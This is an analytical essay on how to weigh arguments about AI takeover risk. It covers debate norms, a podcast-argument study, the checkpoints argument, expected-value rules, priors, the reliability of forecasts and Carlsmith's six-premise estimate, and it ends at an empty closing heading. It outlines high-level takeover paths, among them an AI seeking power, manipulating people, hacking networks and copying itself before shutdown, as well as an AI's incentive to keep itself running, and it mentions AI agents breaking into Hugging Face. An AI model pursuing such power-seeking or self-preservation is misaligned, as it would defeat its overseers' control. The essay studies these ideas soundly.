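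A person can also weaken a claim without admitting it. Yudkowsky complains about critics who imply that his institute's work is futile and then, when pressed, say it has a 10 percent chance of being necessary, which is enough to justify funding it. He had wanted to argue about whether 10 percent was the right number. Doomers can retreat in the same way, from "AI will kill everyone" to "you can't rule it out". The weaker claim may still justify doing something, but anyone who retreats to it should say that they have given up the stronger one. By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend their near certainty when someone attacks it.

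He also considers it rude to give a reason that isn't your real one, because your opponent may go to the trouble of refuting it and find that you haven't changed your mind at all. He asks people to start with the reason whose refutation would most weaken their view.

### Four things "they have no argument" can mean

Some people who fear an AI takeover really have no argument for it. Someone who has read the headlines may feel sure that AI will end badly but be unable to say how. They should admit this to a critic. They don't have to stop worrying, because they may be relying on someone they have good reason to trust, but they can't expect the critic to worry just because they do.

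A person may also have an argument and not state it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it as well as technology executives. The statement contains no argument, but we can't infer from this that the signatories had none. If someone asks a signatory why she signed, she should give her reasons or say where to read them.

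Others make their argument through a story, often the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. The claim behind it is that people are bad at saying exactly what they want, so a powerful system that does what they asked for may do something they hate. Someone who tells the story should state this claim plainly and give a reason to think that AI developers are in Midas's position. The myth shows how a wish can go wrong, but not how often developers' instructions go wrong or whether developers could take them back. The critic should address the claim rather than the story, because the claim could be true even though the myth is fiction.

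The last possibility, and the only one that is logical rudeness, is that someone has stated an argument and ignores the objections to it, as Dana did. Dana owes Sam an answer or a concession, or at least an admission that she doesn't know what to say about the chips. Evidence can deserve a response too. Pw201's entry gives the example of someone who ignores all the fossils biologists have dug up and says that only a videotape of evolution would satisfy him. A sceptic who dismisses every experiment on AI systems and asks to see an actual takeover does much the same. So does a doomer who always answers good test results by saying that a scheming system would behave well too, but never says what evidence would be reassuring.

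A critic who hears no argument should therefore usually start by asking for one. She can fairly complain once she has raised an objection and the other person has ignored it.

### When is it reasonable to decline a debate?

People can owe an answer without owing a debate, and nobody has time to answer every critic. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post gave ordinary reasons for staying silent. One said he sometimes doesn't reply because the other person's point is good and he needs to think about it. Another had put off replying because a proper answer would take a lot of effort and he wasn't sure he was still arguing in good faith. A third thought people become more hostile the more public a debate is, since hostility wins them status. Refusing to debate is therefore only weak evidence that someone has no answer.

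You can reasonably decline to argue if you have already answered the objection in print and can say where, or if the critic hasn't read the argument she is attacking. You can also reasonably refuse a live debate that rewards quick jokes, and offer to reply in writing. Yudkowsky and Soares have written a book, so they don't have to repeat its contents whenever someone asks. But if a critic raises an objection the book doesn't deal with, telling her to read the book doesn't answer it.

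How much people need to defend their views also depends on what they want from others. A woman who worries about AI in private doesn't owe strangers an argument, but if she asks governments to ban a technology, she owes the public a reply to the best objections. A colleague may give that reply on her behalf. A company that wants to go on building the technology has the same obligation. People who decline to debate shouldn't claim that their opponents have no reply.

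### How doomers and sceptics argue on a podcast

Researchers can check whether people who fear an AI catastrophe give arguments for their fear. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's interviews typically last two to three hours, so guests have time to explain their views.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects on people, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined their summaries. The models used the same process to break each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions on topics from jobs to friendship. Of these,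 209 were about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

Across the whole collection, not just on existential risk, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 supporting premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones and 5.33 for neutral ones. The gap between pessimists and optimists is small, about four extra premises for every ten conclusions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pessimists on this podcast offered fear instead of argument. On any given topic, the two sides also used a similar mix of premises, so the pessimists did not rely more on value judgements.

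Adding premises does not necessarily make an argument stronger. If a conclusion needs every premise to be true, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, then the chance that all of them are true is 59 percent with five premises and 53 percent with six. An extra premise helps if it supports the conclusion independently of the others. Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any of the premises were true. They suggest that pessimists may simply have felt obliged to argue at greater length.

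Two of the guests gave arguments for their views. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and he gave three separate arguments for this. One was that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them, and it will block the attempts like a spam filter. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. That comparison alone would be only an analogy, but he also gave a reason. He said that guaranteeing safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, nobody can guarantee safety, but it doesn't follow that control will probably fail, since people rely every day on software that nobody can guarantee.

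Koçak and colleagues then had the models compare optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, leaving out pairs from the same person. The models classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and looked for the premises where the disagreement began.

| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often guests used such premises |
|---|---|---|
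| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, though they talked a great deal about facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Fear may have influenced the pessimists' forecasts, as hope may have influenced the optimists', but an opponent can still argue with a forecast.

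These results warrant caution. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the summaries, not the interviews, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out or tidied up. The models also extracted arguments on the assumption that guests meant to be coherent, and supplied at least one missing premise for 76 percent of conclusions. A guest who spoke vaguely may therefore appear in the data with a better argument than he gave. Finally, the people Fridman invites to talk for hours are probably unusually willing to give reasons, so the study is weak evidence about protesters or people posting on social media.

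### Andreessen's charge of unscientific speculation

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, accuses doomers of being unscientific in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asks what hypothesis they are testing and what would falsify it, and says their main answer is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen. If this were all they said, he would be right to complain, because whoever makes a claim has to support it. But his charge is about the quality of their case, and a claim that nobody can yet test may still be true.

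He also addresses the danger itself, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control. He says it has no motive to kill anyone because it did not evolve through a struggle for survival as animals did. Koçak and colleagues found similar reasoning in six of the optimistic arguments on the podcast.

Doomers reply, in Swoboda and colleagues' summary, that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to want the same means, such as power and survival. The thesis may be wrong, but a sceptic who has heard it and only repeats that AI didn't evolve is doing what Dana did.

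Andreessen also likens the movement to a cult and says that some of its members are paid to be doomers. If he had said only this, he would have been explaining why his critics hold their views instead of answering their arguments, which is one of Suber's types of rudeness. But he also gives other arguments, which readers can assess separately.

### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues set out and tested the premises of three arguments that sceptics often make in the media. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so readers have reason to check whether the paper presents the sceptics' arguments fairly.

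According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is doing now, because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both the investment and the worry. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They accept that there may be some trade-off. Their examples show that politicians still deal with present harms, but not how much more politicians would have done without the talk of extinction.

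The argument that talk of a takeover is a distraction does not address whether the danger is real. If a takeover is a serious possibility, it deserves some attention even at the expense of other problems, and if it isn't, any attention is wasted. Sceptics who call the talk a distraction therefore usually need a separate argument that a takeover doesn't deserve the attention. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complains that the idea takes the focus away from more important things, but she also calls it very unlikely and says she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Yudkowsky would want her to lead with her doubts about the danger if they are her main reason.

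According to the argument from human frailty, AI could cause an existential catastrophe only with the help of human failings, such as recklessness, malice or careless regulation. People have good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every bad decision counts as a failing, then all harm from technology involves one, and the argument is no longer a guide to what to fix.

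They also note that this argument leaves open whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. A doomer could accept its first premise, since building a superintelligence that nobody can control would be an extreme example of human failing.

Only the checkpoints argument addresses the danger directly. Under this argument, superintelligence may be possible and may have goals that conflict with ours, but people would have several chances to stop it. They could refuse to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". If people would reliably take one of these chances, a takeover is improbable even if everything else the doomers say is true.

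Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these chances come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The remaining chance is to stop before building one. But developers might not recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, and competing companies might not agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

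The first of these replies depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at planning and persuasion will be hard to outwit, but listing what it could do does not show that it would succeed, especially while it still depends on people to run power stations and make chips. The reply is also less effective against Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect dangers to grow continuously and with warning, giving people chances to intervene while AI systems are still much weaker.

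The point about competition is stronger, though one refusal in 2023 is limited evidence of what companies would do if they could see the danger for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pinker that people can avoid the danger by not building the machine, but they doubt that people will hold back without an international effort to make them.

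## How strong must the case be before fear or action is justified?

An international halt to AI development would need a far stronger case than a grant to study the danger. People who disagree about whether the case for fearing an AI takeover is "strong enough" may agree about the evidence but be making different decisions. One may be deciding whether to take the danger seriously, another whether to believe a takeover will happen, and another whether to make everyone else bear the burden of preventing it.

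### Taking a danger seriously, believing in it and making others pay

Taking a danger seriously means looking into it and accepting small sacrifices to reduce it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for little more than this. Its premises are that people will eventually develop superintelligence, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of this within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. The 1 percent is the chance of superintelligence, not of a takeover. Someone who accepts it, and thinks a superintelligence would have a one in ten chance of taking over, ends up with a 0.1 percent chance of a takeover by a superintelligence developed within five years.

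The sceptical contributor to *The basic argument for AI safety* rejects even the 1 percent, because this is only one of many decades in which superintelligence could arrive. That argument would be good if we knew nothing about this decade, but we know that companies are now trying to build superintelligence, which nobody was doing in, for example, the 1450s.

Believing that a takeover will happen requires a much stronger case than fearing one. There is no exact line, but few people would say they believe something they think less likely than not. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who puts the probability of extinction from misalignment at 2.6 percent. He rejects the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares and expects humanity to survive. Without contradicting himself, he is also appalled by his own number and tells his readers that a misaligned superintelligence is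 much more likely to kill them than a car accident is.

Action against AI risk is harder to justify when it restricts other people. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they want governments to criminalise AI research, forbid people to own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight, and destroy rogue data centres, by air strike if necessary. The reviewer thinks this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) summarises a similar complaint from the economist Tyler Cowen, that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state for the sake of a risk that is far from certain. Governments ban drunk driving even though most drunk drivers get home safely, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a ban. Whether a ban is justified depends on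 how large the risk is, how much the ban reduces it and what people lose by obeying.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Those quantities fit into a simple rule. A measure is worth taking if

$$p \times r \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a takeover without the measure, $r$ is the share of that probability the measure removes, $L$ is the loss if a takeover happens, and $C$ is what the measure costs.

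The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose a takeover would be as bad as the death of all eight billion people, and society would pay up to $1 million to save a life, so that $L$ is $8,000 trillion. A programme of independent safety tests costs $10 billion and removes 1 percent of the risk. A long worldwide halt costs $200 trillion, mostly in forgone medicines and wealth, and removes 25 percent of the risk.

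| Credence in a takeover | Expected benefit of the tests (cost: $10 billion) | Expected benefit of the halt (cost: $200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $80 billion: worth it | $2 trillion: not worth it |
| 5% | $4 trillion: worth it | $100 trillion: not worth it |
| 50% | $40 trillion: worth it | $1,000 trillion: worth it |

On these numbers, the tests are worth it for anyone whose credence is above 0.0125 percent, while the halt is worth it only above 10 percent. The blogger whose credence is 2.6 percent should therefore pay for the tests and oppose the halt.

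Whether the halt is justified depends on $r$ as much as on $p$. If some countries cheated and the halt removed only 5 percent of the risk, its expected benefit at a credence of 50 percent would be $200 trillion, just enough to cover its cost. If the halt shifted development to more reckless companies, $r$ could be negative. In that case, a higher credence in a takeover would be a stronger reason to oppose the halt. Someone who argues from "AI will probably kill us" to "governments must stop it" therefore also needs to estimate $r$.

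The rule also treats each decision as final. Tests may reveal that the danger is larger or smaller than expected, which would help governments decide later whether to impose a halt. The tests are therefore worth more than the table shows.

### What makes a claim extraordinary?

Reason's reviewer also says that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence, but offer thought experiments instead. The reviewer overstates their view by saying they believe research will inevitably produce superintelligence. But they do claim that building it with present methods would kill everyone, and it is fair to ask for very good evidence of that.

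The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan about extraordinary claims in 1979. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, notes that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Deming traces the idea to David Hume's essay on miracles, where a claim is extraordinary if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it. A report that a dead man has come back to life is extraordinary because it contradicts a great many observations of people staying dead. A claim isn't extraordinary merely because it is new or because most people reject it. By this definition, the claim that AI will take over isn't extraordinary, because there is no large body of observations of superintelligences living peacefully with humans to contradict it.

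The psychologist Mary Murphy offers a looser definition in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, a discussion among scientists. She says claims are extraordinary only relative to ordinary ones, which are ordinary because they fit the prevailing theories, methods and results. This definition is hard to apply to superintelligence, which has no prevailing theory for a claim to fit or violate.

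*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that it isn't extraordinary to say AI could be harmful. That is true, but Reason was attacking a much stronger claim, and showing that AI could be harmful isn't enough to establish it.

The slogan is more useful when put in terms of probability. A claim is extraordinary if its prior is very low, and evidence is extraordinary if its likelihood ratio is very high. The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to move from a given prior to a given credence.

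| Prior | To reach 5% | To reach 50% | To reach 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 53,000 | about 1 million | about 199 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 53 | 999 | about 199,000 |
| 1 in 10 | already there | 9 | about 1,800 |

A person who starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 53 should end up at about 5 percent. That gives her good reason to pay for the tests, but it is far below Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent. The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore applies much more to Yudkowsky than to someone who wants more research.

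Deming adds that extraordinary evidence is an extraordinarily large number of observations, not a special kind of evidence. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024. Ten experiments with the same design flaw are not independent, because the flaw could produce the same false result in all of them.

### Which past events should we compare AI with?

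People arrive at very different priors by comparing AI with different things. One comparison is with earlier predictions that the world was about to end, all of which were wrong. Their failure is a reason for a low prior, but a weaker one than it seems. The record would contain only failures however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test, since people survive those and can count both the correct predictions and the wrong ones.

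The blogger Scott Alexander gives two other comparisons in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none of them killed humanity, so the extinction rate is about 0 percent. But about a dozen times, one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the older species disappeared, so the rate is about 100 percent. Alexander believes neither number and uses them to show that anyone can pick a class of past events to suit their conclusion. Contributors to LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

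Both comparisons are weak even on their own terms. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), so the record of past inventions can't show that the next one is almost risk-free. In the species comparison, Alexander says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors, but a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor or losing a slow competition for food.

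Encounters between human societies are a closer match for an AI takeover, because a takeover need not kill anyone. When a much better-armed people arrived, the people already living there often lost their land and self-government. Japan, however, stayed independent after American warships arrived in 1853. Both sides in these encounters were human and could trade, intermarry and copy each other's weapons, which people may not be able to do with AI systems.

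Which of these classes someone chooses depends on what they think AI is. AI belongs with the printing press if it remains a tool, but with the stronger species or the invading army if it comes to pursue its own goals more cleverly than people can. Someone who says "technology has always been fine" assumes that AI is a tool, which is the point in dispute.

A person who can't decide can weigh the classes. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that AI belongs with ordinary inventions, where she puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and gives 10 percent to the class of stronger rivals, where she puts it at 50 percent. Her overall figure is

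$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0509,$$

or about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. To get her down to 0.1 percent, a sceptic would have to persuade her that the frightening comparison deserves almost no weight, or that it is much less frightening than she thinks.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the habit of giving every imaginable catastrophe at least a 1 percent chance because smaller disasters have happened. Factories burn down every year, but that doesn't mean there is a 1 percent chance of every factory in a country burning down on the same night. This is a good reason not to treat 1 percent as a minimum. But a sceptic who uses this argument against fear of AI must still explain why AI systems would fail independently, as factories do, when one company may run millions of copies of the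 same system.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

Alexander was replying to a blog post by Cowen that The Free Press reprinted. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) says that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also thinks that the longer people talk about the future, the likelier destruction seems to them, because it's easy to describe everything being destroyed and hard to describe how a new and complicated society would hold together.

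Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it'll be fine. He imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what it was going to do, but they wouldn't conclude from this that there was nothing to worry about.

Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium. Alexander answers that listing 100 possibilities doesn't make the chance that they kill us 1 percent, because nothing makes the possibilities equally likely. If they were, anyone could make the danger as small as he liked by adding harmless items to the list. Many of the possibilities may also end the same way. If 30 of 100 equally likely scenarios end in a takeover, the chance of a takeover is 30 percent,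 even though each scenario is improbable.

Alexander also rejects the idea that a danger has a probability of zero until someone proves it exists. At the start of the coronavirus outbreak, he says, doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, though nobody had studied whether it could.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe, but it doesn't make anything dangerous either. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 percent. That rule would give 50 percent each to "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will ignore us", and those probabilities can't all be right. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, just as it did with the list of 100. Alexander doesn't use this rule for AI. He puts the chance of extinction at 33 percent, which he says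 he reached after thinking about the question a lot, but he doesn't show how.

Cowen's point about pessimism also still holds after the reply. If ruin really is easier to imagine than order, people who have spent a long time imagining ruin should lower their estimates of its likelihood somewhat. His point doesn't establish how far they should lower them, and he doesn't say what probability he means by "distant possibility."

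Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander's post doesn't address. He thinks the calm decades in which most living Americans grew up are ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are. He also thinks AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, so he expects an American pause would just let China catch up. In terms of the rule, he is saying that a halt has a high $C$ and a low $r$. This would be a serious objection to halting AI even if the danger were quite large, but it is not an objection to worrying about AI. Cowen himself has funded work on making AI systems do what their makers intend.

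### Do earlier false alarms count against the next one?

Alexander argues in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution* that if people keep warning about AI and nothing terrible happens, whether we should stop listening depends on what they said. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says 100 mg may not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

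The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill. To see how much the safe doses should count against such a warning, suppose one theory says that each step carries a 2 percent chance of disaster and another says there is no chance at all. Someone who begins with even odds between them and sees three safe steps should now give the first theory

$$\frac{0.98^3}{0.98^3 + 1} \approx 0.485,$$

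or 48.5 percent. Her credence has barely moved. But if the first theory had said 90 percent at each step, three safe steps would take it from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. People who gave modest warnings about earlier AI systems have therefore lost very little credibility, and anyone who confidently predicted disaster from them should have lost nearly all of it.

Small predictive failures still add up. After 35 safe steps, the theory that each step carried a 2 percent risk would have about a one in three chance of being true. Alexander resists applying this reasoning to AI because each new system is more powerful than the last, just as each dose of the drug is larger. He contrasts this with someone who predicts before every election that one party will abolish democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely each time, so her failed predictions should count against her.

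The drug comparison assumes that some dose is fatal. Alexander defends this assumption for AI by saying it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. This is hard to deny, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an AI could do these things without being able to take control of the world, so his argument shows that some level of AI capability is dangerous, but not that any level is the equivalent of a fatal dose.

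Past safety is even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their prediction is about superintelligence, which nobody has built. The prediction is untested, so they can't claim credit for it yet either.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the probability estimates themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. A forecaster can base a probability on a record of similar events, a theory of how the event comes about, or judgement alone.

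Car insurers can estimate risk from a record of similar events. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using a theory of impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from these how often large ones should occur, and can use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement. In the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best of its kind, a fairly high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low one among the experienced forecasters.

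Narayanan and Kapoor show why forecasters' track records can't tell us whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never goes below 1 percent, even when the truth is one in a million. This affects only a small share of her forecasts and makes her score on those only slightly worse, so chance easily hides the difference. They estimate that detecting it with a standard scoring method would take around a hundred million forecasts, assuming the two predict different events. If both predicted the same events, around a hundred thousand should be enough, but nobody has made that many forecasts of catastrophes.

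They also make the political argument that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a controversial guess doesn't count as a reason. They ask how a government could justify to companies and users that they must give up openly released AI models they benefit from because of a number a forecaster can't explain.

This is a strong case against treating "10 percent" as a measurement, but it is just as strong against "0.01 percent". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is tiny. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say in the same essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They promise to argue for this elsewhere, and they need a separate argument because the unreliability of the estimates can't support it. They want policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. A government that doesn't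 know the risk should also ask whether those policies would be enough if the risk were high.

A government also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to name a number. In the example of the halt, the break-even credence was 10 percent, so a government that accepts the other figures but rejects the halt is acting as if the probability were below 10 percent. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus makes a related point in her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), which is that people who state probabilities can be held to account for them.

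Someone can accept all this and still distrust the numbers. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) defends putting numbers on uncertainty in general, but holds that a 15 percent P(doom) differs in kind from the probability that a bridge collapses. Engineers who disagree about a bridge still agree on what makes bridges fall, so they know which measurements would bring their estimates closer, whereas people who disagree about AI also disagree about how a takeover would happen, or whether it could. It would therefore be sensible to try the rule with a wide range of credences and prefer measures that pass at most of them. The tests in the example pass at every credence in the table, while the halt passes only at the highest.

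### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A critic may object that, under this rule, even a one in a trillion chance of a large enough loss seems to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because if he does exist, disbelief leads to an eternity in hell. They add that some people count all the humans who might ever be born among the losses from extinction, which would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority at all times.

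Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the principle behind such arguments "recklessness". Under this principle, for any guaranteed payoff and any probability, however tiny, some larger payoff at that probability would be better than the guaranteed one. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says that he will otherwise torture a trillion people in another universe. If you don't believe him, he can raise the number to a trillion trillion. He can keep adding zeros more easily than you can justify lowering the probability you assign to his threat, so if you accept recklessness, you will eventually have to hand over the wallet.

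Most people think that something has gone wrong here, though philosophers disagree about what. We can't solve the problem by ignoring every small probability, because a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one in 10,000 chance that a vital valve will fail. One problem with the stranger's threat is that you have no more reason to believe it than to believe its opposite, that he will torture the trillion people if you *do* pay.

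The objection therefore applies to someone who has no evidence for a takeover except that it is conceivable, and who relies on trillions of future lives to make up for the lack of evidence. It also applies to someone whose policy would seem absurd if the only loss were the death of everyone now alive. It doesn't apply to Christiano, whose estimate is about 50 percent, or to the blogger whose estimate is 2.6 percent. People insure their homes against fires that are far less likely than that. It also doesn't apply to the tests in the example, which were worth their cost at 0.1 percent even when only living people were counted.

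The objection has some force in the cases between these. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in a million, but wants to halt AI because future generations might never be born, is relying almost entirely on the size of the loss. She should be much less confident in her conclusion than multiplying the probability by the loss would suggest, because a small mistake in her reasoning could easily matter more than the one-in-a-million chance.

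The tiny number may also be how much one action reduces the risk, rather than the risk itself. One donation to AI safety research has very little chance of preventing a takeover, even if a takeover is likely. One vote also has very little chance of deciding an election, but people don't normally call voting fanatical. It makes more sense to ask what all the research or all the votes could achieve together.

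### Who has to prove what?

Anyone who wants others to take the risk of an AI takeover seriously has to explain how it could happen and give some evidence that AI is heading that way, but doesn't have to show that it is likely. Claiming that a takeover *will* happen requires evidence strong enough to overcome a reasonable sceptic's prior, and how bad a takeover would be is not evidence that it will happen.

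Someone who calls for a halt doesn't need to believe a takeover is more likely than not. But unlike someone who only holds that belief, he has to show that the halt would reduce the risk and that the reduction is worth what people would lose, and he has to be able to explain this to them.

A sceptic who says "you haven't convinced me" only has to point out where the argument fails, but if she says that the risk is practically zero, she is making a claim about its size and has to give reasons for it. Suppose she puts the chance of a takeover at one in 10,000. She could get there by being 99 percent sure that nobody will build superintelligence, and 99 percent sure that people would keep control of it if somebody did. The second figure is harder to defend than it looks, because it applies only if somebody has built superintelligence. She would then have been badly wrong about what AI can do,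 and should be less sure that she knows how to control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", because the people with high estimates are the ones who want governments to restrict freedom. They are right about the restrictions, but a company that builds a system it may not be able to control also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Drug companies have to test a new medicine before they sell it, even if no one has shown that it's poisonous. It's reasonable to ask AI companies to do the same, even if no one has shown that a takeover is probable. Cowen could fairly reply that no inventor of the printing press could have proved it safe. No one can prove that nothing terrible will ever happen, so governments have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and they should ask for more as the systems become more powerful.

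## Which steps must an argument for AI takeover establish?

A takeover story can be convincing as a whole even if one part of it is weak. Writing it out as a list of premises lets critics say which one they reject, and lets people work out how likely the conclusion is by putting a probability on each premise. That probability depends heavily on how the story is divided into premises, and both doomers and sceptics can easily get the arithmetic wrong.

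### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a complete argument for catastrophe by 2070 and gave each step a probability. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system need not be a superintelligence, because it only has to beat people at some tasks.

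| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021, if the premises above it are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
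| Some of them do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In April 2021, Carlsmith thought the chance of this kind of catastrophe was about 5 percent. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, but fairly small changes to the individual estimates would be enough, since raising both 40 percent figures to 57 percent doubles the result.

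Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40 percent chance that humanity would permanently lose power applies only to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but he saw a very big difference between such damage and the loss of all human power. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, by an estimate he cites, but its government survived.

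He also gave reasons to doubt the other steps. Companies might not need APS systems, because collections of specialised tools could do most of the work. Developers might remove most unintended power-seeking by selecting strongly against it in training, and ordinary tests might reveal many of the remaining problems. He expected smaller failures to come first, so damage would reach a trillion dollars only if people had not responded to them adequately. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, and expected less responsible companies to use risky systems and pressure others to follow.

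Carlsmith told readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He was also uneasy that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", because he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong.

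### What Yudkowsky and Soares leave unstated

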